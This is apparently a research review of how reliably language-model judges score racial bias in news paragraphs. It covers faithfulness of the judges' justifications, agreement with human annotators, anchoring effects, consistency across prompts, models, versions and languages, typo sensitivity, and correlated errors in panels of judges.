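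Making the model answer each part of the rubric before it gives a score can keep its reasoning relevant. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compared six prompts for matching patients to clinical trials. The best one had the model assess every criterion before giving a verdict, and it did better than a prompt that only told the model to think step by step. With a bias rubric, the model could similarly answer whether the text generalises about a group, whether it mentions ethnicity without a reason, and whether it leaves a racist quotation unchallenged.

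### Do the reasons explain the score?

A justification is faithful if it gives the model's actual reasons for the score. A reader can't tell this from the justification alone, because a model can give a good reason for a score it reached in some other way. Researchers therefore change a detail that should make no difference and check whether the score or the justification changes.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models as judges that compared summaries of documents. In the main test, one language model wrote both summaries, with the same content in different words, but the researchers labelled one as coming from a language model and the other as coming from an older kind of program. After the judge gave its verdict, the researchers swapped the labels and asked again.

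Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, as they still changed it in 76% to 82% of cases. In a third method, the judge first wrote notes with quotations for each criterion, then scored the summaries from those notes without adding or changing anything. Only 5% to 22% of its verdicts changed.

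This is good evidence for fixing the quotations before the score, but the comparison has some flaws. The paper describes the second method as reasoning first, but the published prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation and has no place for notes. Its poor result may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning first. The third method also rated most of the equivalent pairs as ties, so there was often no preference for the labels to reverse. Tapwal and colleagues did not test whether the method agreed better with people, so its steadier verdicts may not be more accurate.

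The explanations also changed, even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference between explanations of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the explanations would be less alike than unrelated texts normally are, so the figure may measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed. In a separate test, they padded one summary with repetitive text. The judges prompted to consider the four criteria shifted towards the padded summary by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for the simple method and at most 2 for the method with fixed notes. A list of criteria can evidently give a model more ways to justify a preference unrelated to them.

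In a news study, the label might be the publisher's name. If a model gives a paragraph a higher score because it comes from a tabloid, the justification may still mention only the wording. The justification may also leave out the effect of a suspect's ethnicity on the score.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer, because it may describe some of the real causes and omit others. So a researcher who wants to know whether the publisher's name affected a score still has to test for that effect.

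Having another model check the reasons is also risky. The same study used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to detect when a model's output acknowledged that a hint had influenced it. The checker agreed with human annotators in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the acknowledgments it flagged were real. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators in 87% of cases, and 80% of the acknowledgments it flagged were real. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert on whether passages from human rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. That comparison covered only 30 documents, and the models often disagreed with one another.

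### Checks on evidence and reasons

Researchers can check a quotation by deleting the quoted sentence and scoring the paragraph again. Without the claim about young Somali men, the robbery report should drop to a 0, or stay at 1 if the model also scores the words "a Somali refugee" as biased. If the score doesn't change and nothing else in the paragraph could explain it, the quotation probably wasn't the basis for the score. When the model quotes several sentences, researchers should delete them separately and then together, because each may be enough to justify the score.

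People who help with these checks should score the paragraph before they see the model's reasons, which Kuo and colleagues' annotators did not do.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the article for each quotation | Invented or altered sentences | Real sentences that aren't biased |
| Have a person read the quotation in context | Misread or harmless sentences | Bias elsewhere in the article, and missing facts the reader doesn't know |
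| Compare the justification with the rubric | Reasons the rubric doesn't allow | A valid reason that had no effect on the score |
| Delete the evidence and score again | Quotations the score doesn't depend on | A score that depends on the right sentence for the wrong reason |
| Ask for the score first, then for the reasons first | Scores that depend on the order | Mistakes the model makes in both orders |
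| Change the publisher's name | An influence the justification leaves out | Influences the researchers didn't think to test |
| Compare the article with a list of relevant facts | Omissions | Facts missing from the list |
| Have people read a sample of paragraphs scored 0 | Bias the model missed | Rare kinds of bias that aren't in the sample |

The last check is easy to neglect because paragraphs scored 0 normally come with no evidence to examine. In the crime-news study, about 97% of more than 550,000 paragraphs scored 0. If the model had missed bias in only 1% of those, checking its quotations would not have revealed any of the more than 5,000 biased paragraphs it missed.

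## Do model scores agree with human annotators?

Researchers usually check a model's scores by comparing them with human scores. In the most favourable result for racial bias in news, Kuo and colleagues' best model gave the same score as human annotators for 92.5% of paragraphs. This figure overstates the model's accuracy because most of the paragraphs were unbiased and the annotators could see a model's score when they gave their own.

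Little other evidence is directly about race. Shah and colleagues checked some labels by hand but published no agreement figure. A study of 33 news texts found poor agreement. Tests of newer models have measured political bias or persuasive techniques instead.

### The test on crime news

Kuo and colleagues compared the majority score of their five annotators per paragraph with the scores of six models:

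| Model | Exact match | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 0.721 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.3% | 0.702 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5% | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4% | 0.629 | 0.627 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.0% | 0.535 | 0.527 |

Only GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash have an alpha above 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff suggests for tentative conclusions, and no model reaches 0.8. The four highest exact-match rates are within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but those models' kappas range from 0.64 to 0.72.

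The paper doesn't report how much agreement chance alone would produce, but rearranging the formula for kappa gives an estimate for GPT-4o mini:

Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.925 − 0.721) / (1 − 0.721) ≈ 0.73

A judge that assigned scores at random, in the same proportions as GPT-4o mini, would have matched the annotators on about 73% of paragraphs. GPT-4o mini matched them on about 92%, which covers about 19 of the 27 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement.

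The chance agreement of 0.73 also gives a rough estimate of how many of the checked paragraphs were biased. If there were only two labels, biased and unbiased, and the model and the annotators each called the same share of paragraphs, p, biased, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, and p is about 0.16. Kuo and colleagues do not report this figure.

The two shares were probably not equal, however. Alpha falls slightly below kappa when two raters use a label at different rates, and the small gaps in the table fit a sample in which the annotators found bias in about 13% of paragraphs. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 13% and GPT-4o mini about 19%. This would explain how the two models could have the same exact match but different kappas. For every 1,000 paragraphs, their results would look roughly like this:

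| | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased paragraphs it found | 120 | 90 |
| Biased paragraphs it missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 65 | 35 |

Both models make an estimated 75 mistakes, but most of GPT-4o mini's are unbiased paragraphs flagged as biased, while Llama misses almost a third of the biased paragraphs. An editor who reads every flagged paragraph before publication might prefer GPT-4o mini. The estimates depend on the third decimal place of the published figures and treat moderate and extreme bias as one label, so only the general pattern is reliable.

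Kuo and colleagues could have shown this pattern directly by reporting an F2 score for the biased paragraphs alone. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every real case than to avoiding false alarms. They do report F2, but for every model it equals the exact match score, such as 0.925 for 92.5%. This happens when F2 is averaged over all the labels in a way that counts every paragraph equally, including the many unbiased ones.

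### What the crime-news test leaves out

Kuo and colleagues don't say how many paragraphs the annotators scored or how those paragraphs were chosen. The annotators presumably scored a sample, because scoring the whole collection would have required more than 2.7 million human judgements. With a sample of 1,000 paragraphs, each exact-match rate would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, far more than the differences between the top four models.

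The sample was probably not random. By the calculation above, GPT-4o mini flagged nearly a fifth of the checked paragraphs, whereas only about 3% of the whole collection counted as biased. It makes sense to include extra biased paragraphs, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 30, and if a model found 80% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about 14 points. But researchers need to explain how they chose the sample, because both the exact match and the proportion of false alarms among flagged paragraphs would be different in the full collection.

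It is also unclear how the researchers handled paragraphs with no majority score. Five people choosing between three scores can split two, two and one. If the researchers dropped these paragraphs, they removed some of the hardest cases, which would make every model look better.

The most important missing figure is the annotators' agreement with one another. A kappa of 0.72 would be excellent if two people typically reached 0.6 on the same paragraphs, and disappointing if they reached 0.9. For comparison, in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), two people decided which of 600 headlines were about race, immigration or policing. They agreed on 93.8% of the headlines, but their kappa was 0.62, even though judging a headline's topic should be easier than judging whether it is biased. An exact match above 90% is evidently quite ordinary when most texts belong in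 one category.

### Did the model influence the annotators?

The annotators in the crime-news study judged whether a model's score was valid and gave a score of their own. This is a sensible way to find out whether people accept a model's answers, but a poor way to obtain independent reference labels, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring).

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of showing annotators a model's labels in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main texts were 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic, and annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as distrust of vaccines, each excerpt contained. As in the crime-news study, five Prolific workers read each text and the majority decided. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions.

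Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. All five workers agreed with GPT-4's labels 8% of the time without suggestions and up to 38% of the time with them, so agreement among annotators who have all seen the same suggestion is not a sign of accuracy.

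The researchers then graded the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 against independent labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

Showing annotators a model's labels can also change what a study finds. Independent annotators identified four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's labels identified 19. They also felt more confident about the task, although they didn't finish it any faster.

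Some of the extra labels may have been correct. Annotators can easily overlook one of 20 themes, and a suggestion can remind them to look for it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people describe themselves in several languages, found cases where a model identified a relevant label that human annotators had missed. Annotators are less likely to overlook an option when there are only three bias scores, so we can't use the figures from Schroeder and colleagues to estimate how much the crime-news results were inflated.

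Some evidence suggests that the crime-news annotators didn't simply copy the model scores they saw. If GPT-4o mini flagged about 19% of the paragraphs and the annotators only about 13%, they must have rejected many of its flags. But Kuo and colleagues don't say which model's scores the annotators saw. If they saw only GPT-4o mini's, it had an advantage over the other five models, which may partly explain why it ranks first in the table.

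People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. Deciding whether a paragraph contains a "subtle stereotype" is more like the second kind of check.

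Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them. Every answer was also objectively right or wrong, unlike a bias score.

The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* made their own judgement before seeing the model's answer. A study of news bias could do the same to keep the model from influencing its reference labels, and record both the first score and any revision. The first score would serve as the reference label, and the difference between the two would show how strongly the model influenced people.

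### Judging the rewritten paragraphs

Kuo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini and five people per paragraph whether any bias remained in the rewritten versions. The model and the people agreed much less about these rewrites than about the original paragraphs.

The table gives the share of paragraphs with no remaining bias after the third and most thorough rewriting prompt:

| Original score | According to GPT-4o mini | According to people |
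|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias | 90.0% | 56.4% |
| Extreme bias | 86.4% | 44.8% |

If both columns cover the same paragraphs, the model and the annotators must have disagreed about whether any bias remained in at least 41.6% of the formerly extreme ones (86.4 − 44.8). They therefore agreed on at most 58.4%, far below the 92.5% in the first test. The two columns differed by 28 to 42 percentage points for all three prompts and both levels of bias.

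The average bias score from human annotators fell significantly with every rewriting prompt. But a newspaper that checked the results with GPT-4o mini would think it had solved most of the problem, even though its readers would still see bias in more than half of the worst paragraphs.

One likely reason is that the same model wrote the new versions and judged them. When GPT-4o mini rewrites a paragraph, it removes the words it associates with bias, so it detects little bias when it judges the result. A person may still notice that the paragraph mentions a suspect's background for no reason. Using a different model as the judge would show how much of the gap comes from this.

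The annotators could also have been too strict. A factual account of a racist attack is unpleasant to read however carefully it is worded, and some annotators may have scored the events instead of the writing. The researchers could have tested this by mixing in ordinary crime reports that nobody had rewritten. If annotators had found bias in a third of those as well, the rewrites would look much more successful.

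A third possibility is that the annotators saw the model's scores in the first test but not in the second, which would have raised agreement only in the first. The paper describes the second test as similar to the first but doesn't mention whether the annotators saw any scores.

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found a similar gap between models and people in a study of political bias. They cite the 92.5% agreement from the crime-news study, without its kappa, as evidence that models can identify biased paragraphs. In their first experiment, a model replaced emotive words in opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, with milder ones. The changes had no effect on how trustworthy or complete Republican readers found the headlines, or on their willingness to consider the point of view. The researchers then gave six OpenAI models the participants' profiles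 and had them answer as those people would. All six models, including GPT-4o mini, predicted that the milder headlines would make a difference.

In the second experiment, a model changed the framing of the headlines as well as the words, which did improve conservatives' ratings. The simulated readers mostly reacted in the same direction as people, but some of the effects were too large. GPT-4o mini and two other models also wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the new headlines. Trust is not the same as perceived bias, and playing a reader is a different task from applying a rubric. Still, both studies suggest that models overestimate how much removing loaded words from a text affects people.

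### Two other tests of racial bias in news

Shah and colleagues reviewed some of GPT-4o mini's labels by hand and concluded that the model was mostly right about racial, gender and entity bias and about sensationalism, but made mistakes with religious, regional and political bias. In two of the six mistakes they describe, the model labelled reports of drownings and bomb threats as religious bias. In another, it found political bias in a report that the politician Rahul Gandhi had called for more women in politics.

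This review can show what kinds of mistake the model makes but not how often it makes them. The researchers don't say how many articles they read, how they chose them or whether more than one person judged each label. All six examples are false alarms, and none concerns race. We therefore don't know how many racially biased articles the model missed. The researchers then removed every unlabelled article from the dataset, so its users can't look for missed articles either.

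BERT, the best of the smaller classifiers trained on GPT-4o mini's labels, had an F1 of 0.89 for religious bias and 0.62 for racial bias. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o mini, not with people, so the 0.89 doesn't show that BERT is good at recognising religious bias. If GPT-4o mini flags articles because they contain religious words, BERT could get a high score by learning to do the same. The score for racial bias is probably lower partly because few articles had that label.

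Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, measured agreement between model and human scores for racial bias. They chose 11 news articles on subjects such as politics and social issues, then had GPT-4o edit each one and write a new article on the same topic. Six people rated the texts from −3 (biased against a group) to 3 (supportive of it). An article that called immigrants "invaders" would get a score near −3, while one that quoted the people affected could get a 3.

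The researchers then gave the same texts to an LLM judge based on the prompts of Wang and colleagues' Media Bias Detector. For racial bias, its accuracy was 39.4% (13 of 33 texts) and its F1 was 0.27. It gave the same rating to an article that dismissed racism and sexism as fictional and to one that explained why they were wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was counting words instead of following the argument.

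This is much worse than the 92.5% for crime news, but the two tests differ in several ways. A seven-point scale offers more chances to disagree than a three-point one, and a whole article is harder to sum up in one score than a paragraph. The researchers also picked articles they expected to show bias, so a judge couldn't do well by calling nearly everything neutral. A score of 2 instead of 3 lowers accuracy as much as any larger error, even though the judge would have understood the article quite well.

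The prompt may also be part of the problem. The original tool doesn't rate racial bias, so the researchers took its prompt for political lean and replaced the examples. They don't report how well the six raters agreed with one another, though that agreement limits how closely any judge could have matched them. They also recruited the raters by convenience rather than at random. The study is a good reason to test a prompt before using it for a new kind of bias, but it is too small to show how well models judge racial bias in general.

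### Newer models

Studies of newer models also find that they agree with people less than people agree with one another. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on headlines and Facebook posts from news outlets about the Israel–Palestine conflict. The seven possible labels included "unbiased", "biased against Palestine" and "biased against Israel". They treat this as political bias, but their definition of bias against Palestine includes stereotypes about Palestinians, so the study comes closer to covering racial bias than most research on political bias does.

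Three researchers labelled the texts separately, with a kappa between 0.65 and 0.68, then settled their differences by discussion. GPT-5 gave the agreed label to 55.3% of 2,961 texts, with a kappa of 0.34. It tended to answer "unbiased" in difficult cases.

In a second test, with 877 texts, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 68% while its kappa fell to 0.09. Most of these texts were unbiased or unclear, so the model could be right most of the time without recognising much bias. A news outlet's ordinary output is likely to have a similar mix. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt didn't help, but this comparison is less certain because the researchers tried the prompts on different numbers of texts.

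*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) gave models an easier task. Each model saw three articles written by a language model under the same headline, one socialist, one capitalist and one neutral, and had to pick the neutral one. The models' choices agreed with human judgements with a kappa between 0.40 and 0.47. Real news doesn't come with two deliberately slanted versions for comparison, so agreement would probably be lower on ordinary articles.

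Fettach and De Bie's results look more encouraging at first. With ten annotated articles in its prompt, Kimi K3, the best of the six 2026 models they tested, came close to the human annotators at identifying which of nine mental shortcuts an article exploits (F1 of 0.685 against 0.745).

The gap is a little misleading because one of the nine categories, the repetition of a claim until it seems true, occurred in 45 of the 50 articles, so a model could report it every time. Without this category, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 and the annotators 0.64. The comparison with people is also inexact, since the models were scored against final labels that a third person had reviewed, while the annotators were scored against each other before that review.

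The models did much worse at finding the passages responsible, with a best F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the two annotators. At least 95% of each model's quotations matched the article exactly, so the models copied accurately but chose the wrong passages. An editor who asked why a model had flagged an article would often get a real quotation that doesn't support the answer.

Of the passages that a model marked as unduly negative and no annotator marked for anything, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length. Under the codebook, a passage is unduly negative only if the article gives negative facts more weight than they deserve. Crime reports are full of words like "attack" and "victim", so a model that flags negative words could easily mistake an unpleasant subject for biased writing.

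Of the nine categories, stereotyping is the closest to racial bias, although it also covers groups such as poor families. It occurred in only 14 of the 50 articles. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.53 on whether an article contained it, and the models' average F1 for finding the right passages was 0.18. With so few articles, these figures are too uncertain to show whether newer models recognise racial stereotypes better than the models that Kuo and colleagues tested.

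## Do models agree with each other and with themselves?

A study's figures for racial bias shouldn't depend on which day the researchers ran the model or how they phrased the rubric. Researchers can check this in four ways: run the same model twice, reword the prompt without changing its meaning, give the same prompt to different models, or compare successive versions of one model. Most measurements so far come from other tasks, such as marking essays, so they show what to check for but not how much scores for news would change.

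### The same model, run twice

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word, so in theory its scores should repeat exactly, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that temperature 0 gave repeatable marks for structured questions but not for whole essays. Judging whether a paragraph is "balanced" is probably more like marking an essay than marking a structured question.

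Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 16 models compare pairs of chatbot answers several times at temperature 0. Consistency, where 1 means identical verdicts, averaged 0.943 on one collection and 0.911 on a harder one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in all three runs for 94% of texts. But in *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent model on one benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Temperature may explain part of this difference. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

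A model can judge consistently and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B, the most consistent model that Norman and colleagues tested, chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

### The same model, reworded

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) calls the second kind of consistency inter-prompt reliability, which is how stable a model's answers are when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. A model responds to the exact words in its prompt, so two phrasings that a person would treat as equivalent can lead to different scores.

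*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared the results from several versions of one prompt. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. A researcher who tests a bias rubric only by replacing "moderate" with "mild" could therefore conclude too quickly that the wording doesn't matter. It is safer to have several people write the whole prompt in their own words and run every version on the same sample.

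### Different models, one prompt

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Correlation with human marks, the usual measure of quality, was similar for all the models, at between 0.47 and 0.56. But correlation doesn't show how strict a model is, and Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below.

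On English essays, the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% for two trained human raters. A group of 11 models would naturally have a wider range than two people, but on a fairer measure, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large. Rewording the rubric barely changed the models' ranking by strictness in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

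Two models judging news could therefore agree on which paragraphs are most biased while one flags three times as many as the other. The estimates for crime news suggest there may be a smaller difference in flagging rates between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

Models sometimes match human readers more closely than this. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) gave five models the same prompt for scoring the partisanship of 250 television segments. Scores from Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matched the average human scores with an R² (the share of variation that one set of scores explains in another) between 0.82 and 0.84. The other two models, both open, did somewhat worse. However, overt partisanship on American television is probably easier to recognise than a subtle racial stereotype.

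### Successive versions of one model

When a company updates a model, it may change both the training and the software that runs it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark changed significantly in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more generous than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more generous than its predecessor. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so researchers may not be able to keep using the same version even if they want to.

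Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much less change across four releases of the Chinese model MiniMax. When the model had to pick the better of two answers, its accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next. The two results are compatible, because a model that starts giving both answers lower scores can still pick the same one.

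A group that monitors newspapers for several years could mistake a model update for a change in journalism. It can guard against this by scoring a fixed set of texts with each new version. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100. A set of news texts should deliberately include biased and borderline paragraphs, because a random set this small would contain hardly any.

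### Scanned and scraped text

News archives contain errors introduced by software. Programs that read scanned pages confuse letters and drop punctuation, and programs that collect web pages leave stray spaces and line breaks. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how similar errors affect judgements of social bias.

They started with short scenarios that name two people, such as two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon. The question is who lacked stamina, and the scenario doesn't say. Combining 42 questions with 91 pairs of names gave 3,822 items, spread evenly across seven characteristics, including ethnicity and religion. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a response to each item, and four judges decided whether the response pointed to the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues treated "neither" as a verdict of no bias.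 They then damaged the responses in five ways and had the judges read them again:

- **Typos:** wrong, swapped or missing letters.
- **Informal spelling:** "u" for "you", stretched words like "noonnn" and fillers like "lol".
- **Colloquial markers:** the same informal spelling, but with words such as "lah" and "yaar" from other varieties of English instead of the fillers.
- **Lost punctuation:** missing punctuation marks and capital letters.
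- **Combined:** informal spelling, typos and lost punctuation together.

The table shows results for typos at the level Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real online writing, where each word of three or more letters had a 30% chance of containing a typo.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Changed from "neither" to a person | Changed from a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
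| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

The remaining changes switched the verdict from one person to the other. Combined damage changed more verdicts for every judge, up to 12.3% for Llama. Across the four judges, it led to 102 new findings of bias for religion, 67 for ethnicity and 39 for gender.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to take in the whole response to answer "neither", whereas one legible fragment may be enough for it to pick a person. They didn't check whether that person was the one a stereotype would suggest, so their results show that typos make judges see a response as taking sides, but not whether typos make them see a particular prejudice. For GPT-5.4, changes in the two directions were close to balanced, and some may be ordinary differences between runs.

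Even if typos changed verdicts at similar rates in both directions, they would inflate the count of biased paragraphs, because most news paragraphs are unbiased. Typos changed about 1.6% of GPT-5.4's "neither" verdicts to something else, and about 1.3% of its other verdicts to "neither". Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 paragraphs, of which 30 were biased. Typos would add about 15 false positives and remove less than one real case, so the count would rise from 30 to about 45. The true effect is probably smaller, because the responses tested were unusually ambiguous, and a few typos shouldn't change the verdict on a plain report of a stolen bicycle. Still, a newspaper with poor scans could look more biased than one with clean web text, and older decades could look more biased than recent ones.

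Layout can also affect scores. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, added blank lines, extra spaces and indentation to texts. In two of the three collections where they also tried paraphrasing, the layout changes disrupted the judges' scoring more than the paraphrases did. This is weak evidence because each collection had only ten texts, but removing stray spaces before scoring is easy. To test the effect of scanning errors, researchers can add the mistakes found in their own scans to clean paragraphs and compare the scores.

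### Newspapers in different languages

Some judges also give different scores to the same content in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had judges score professional translations of the same chatbot answers in 23 languages. Average scores from four prompted judges differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. The differences were larger for two stronger judges, at 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B.

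Answers in languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are uncertain, although in a separate group of scoring models, scores still differed by language after the researchers accounted for uncertainty. Asking models to choose the better of two answers doesn't reveal the problem, because the scores for both answers rise together.

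This could skew a comparison of Hindi and English newspapers in either direction, because a high score meant a good answer in the experiment but means a more biased paragraph on a bias scale. Hindi newspapers will look less biased than they are if judges are more lenient in Hindi, but more biased if judges simply tend to give higher numbers in Hindi.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on parallel texts in up to 20 languages per task. Fleiss' kappa between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged only about 0.3. This average exaggerates the inconsistency somewhat, because every answer the models judged was correct, which made chance agreement high. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and still had a kappa of 0.14. Yes/no verdicts were generally more consistent across languages than scores from 1 to 5.

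A press monitor should have people label a sample in each language and adjust the cutoff for bias separately for each one. Zhou and colleagues warn that users can defeat such adjustments by mixing languages, but this is mainly a concern for safety filters, which people try to fool. Translating everything into English would put all the articles on one scale, but it might soften a slur or lose an allusion.

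### Why agreement can be misleading

Suppose 20 of 100 paragraphs are biased. Sixteen contain an open stereotype. The other four blame a series of thefts on "the usual young men from the hostel", which local readers know houses Somali refugees. Three model judges each flag only the 16 open cases, because none has the local information needed to recognise the four allusions. They agree on all 100 paragraphs, so their kappa with one another is 1, but their majority vote finds no more of the biased paragraphs than any one of them alone. If a local reader joined the panel and flagged the allusions, the models would outvote her three to one.

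Now suppose that each of the three judges misses a random fifth of the biased paragraphs, independently of the others. The majority vote misses a paragraph only when at least two judges miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The panel would miss about two of the 20 biased paragraphs instead of four.

Real panels fall between these extremes. A common formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

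effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had 100 human labels. The models' errors were correlated (ρ = 0.391), so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, but 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) differed from the human majority. If the errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have differed.

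Better models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing between chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors.

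Models likely share errors in part because companies train them on similar text with similar methods. If several models learned a racial stereotype from that text, they would share that error too. In Wessel and colleagues' experiment with definitions of bias, GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with Claude's, but because the two models may share errors, this is weak evidence that the ratings were right.

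### Repeated runs and panels

Running a judge several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation and shows which paragraphs are borderline. It can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Yang and colleagues took majority votes from repeated runs of a small Qwen model. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the model made nearly the same errors in each run.

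A panel of different models can cancel out mistakes that only one of them makes. But Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and did worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A panel is still a reasonable choice for researchers who have no human labels and so can't tell which model is best.

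Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges on one collection rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%.

Panels are probably more useful for choosing which paragraphs people should read. Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed. Reviewers should also read some of the unanimous cases, since the judges sometimes all make the same mistake.

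### Separating the judge from the text

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a statistical method at the UK AI Security Institute for estimating how much of a score comes from the judge. For a bias rubric, a simple version would be:

underlying score = baseline + judge effect + text effect

The judge effect is positive for a judge that gives higher scores than average, and the text effect is positive for a text that most judges score highly. The method estimates the cutpoints where the underlying score becomes a 1 or a 2, so it doesn't assume that the two steps are equal. Researchers can add a term for each combination of judge and publisher to check whether one model gives tabloids unusually high scores. Each estimate has an uncertainty range.

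The judges have to score some of the same texts. If one model scores only tabloids and another only broadsheets, no calculation can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the newspaper. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their examples don't show how large these effects are in practice.

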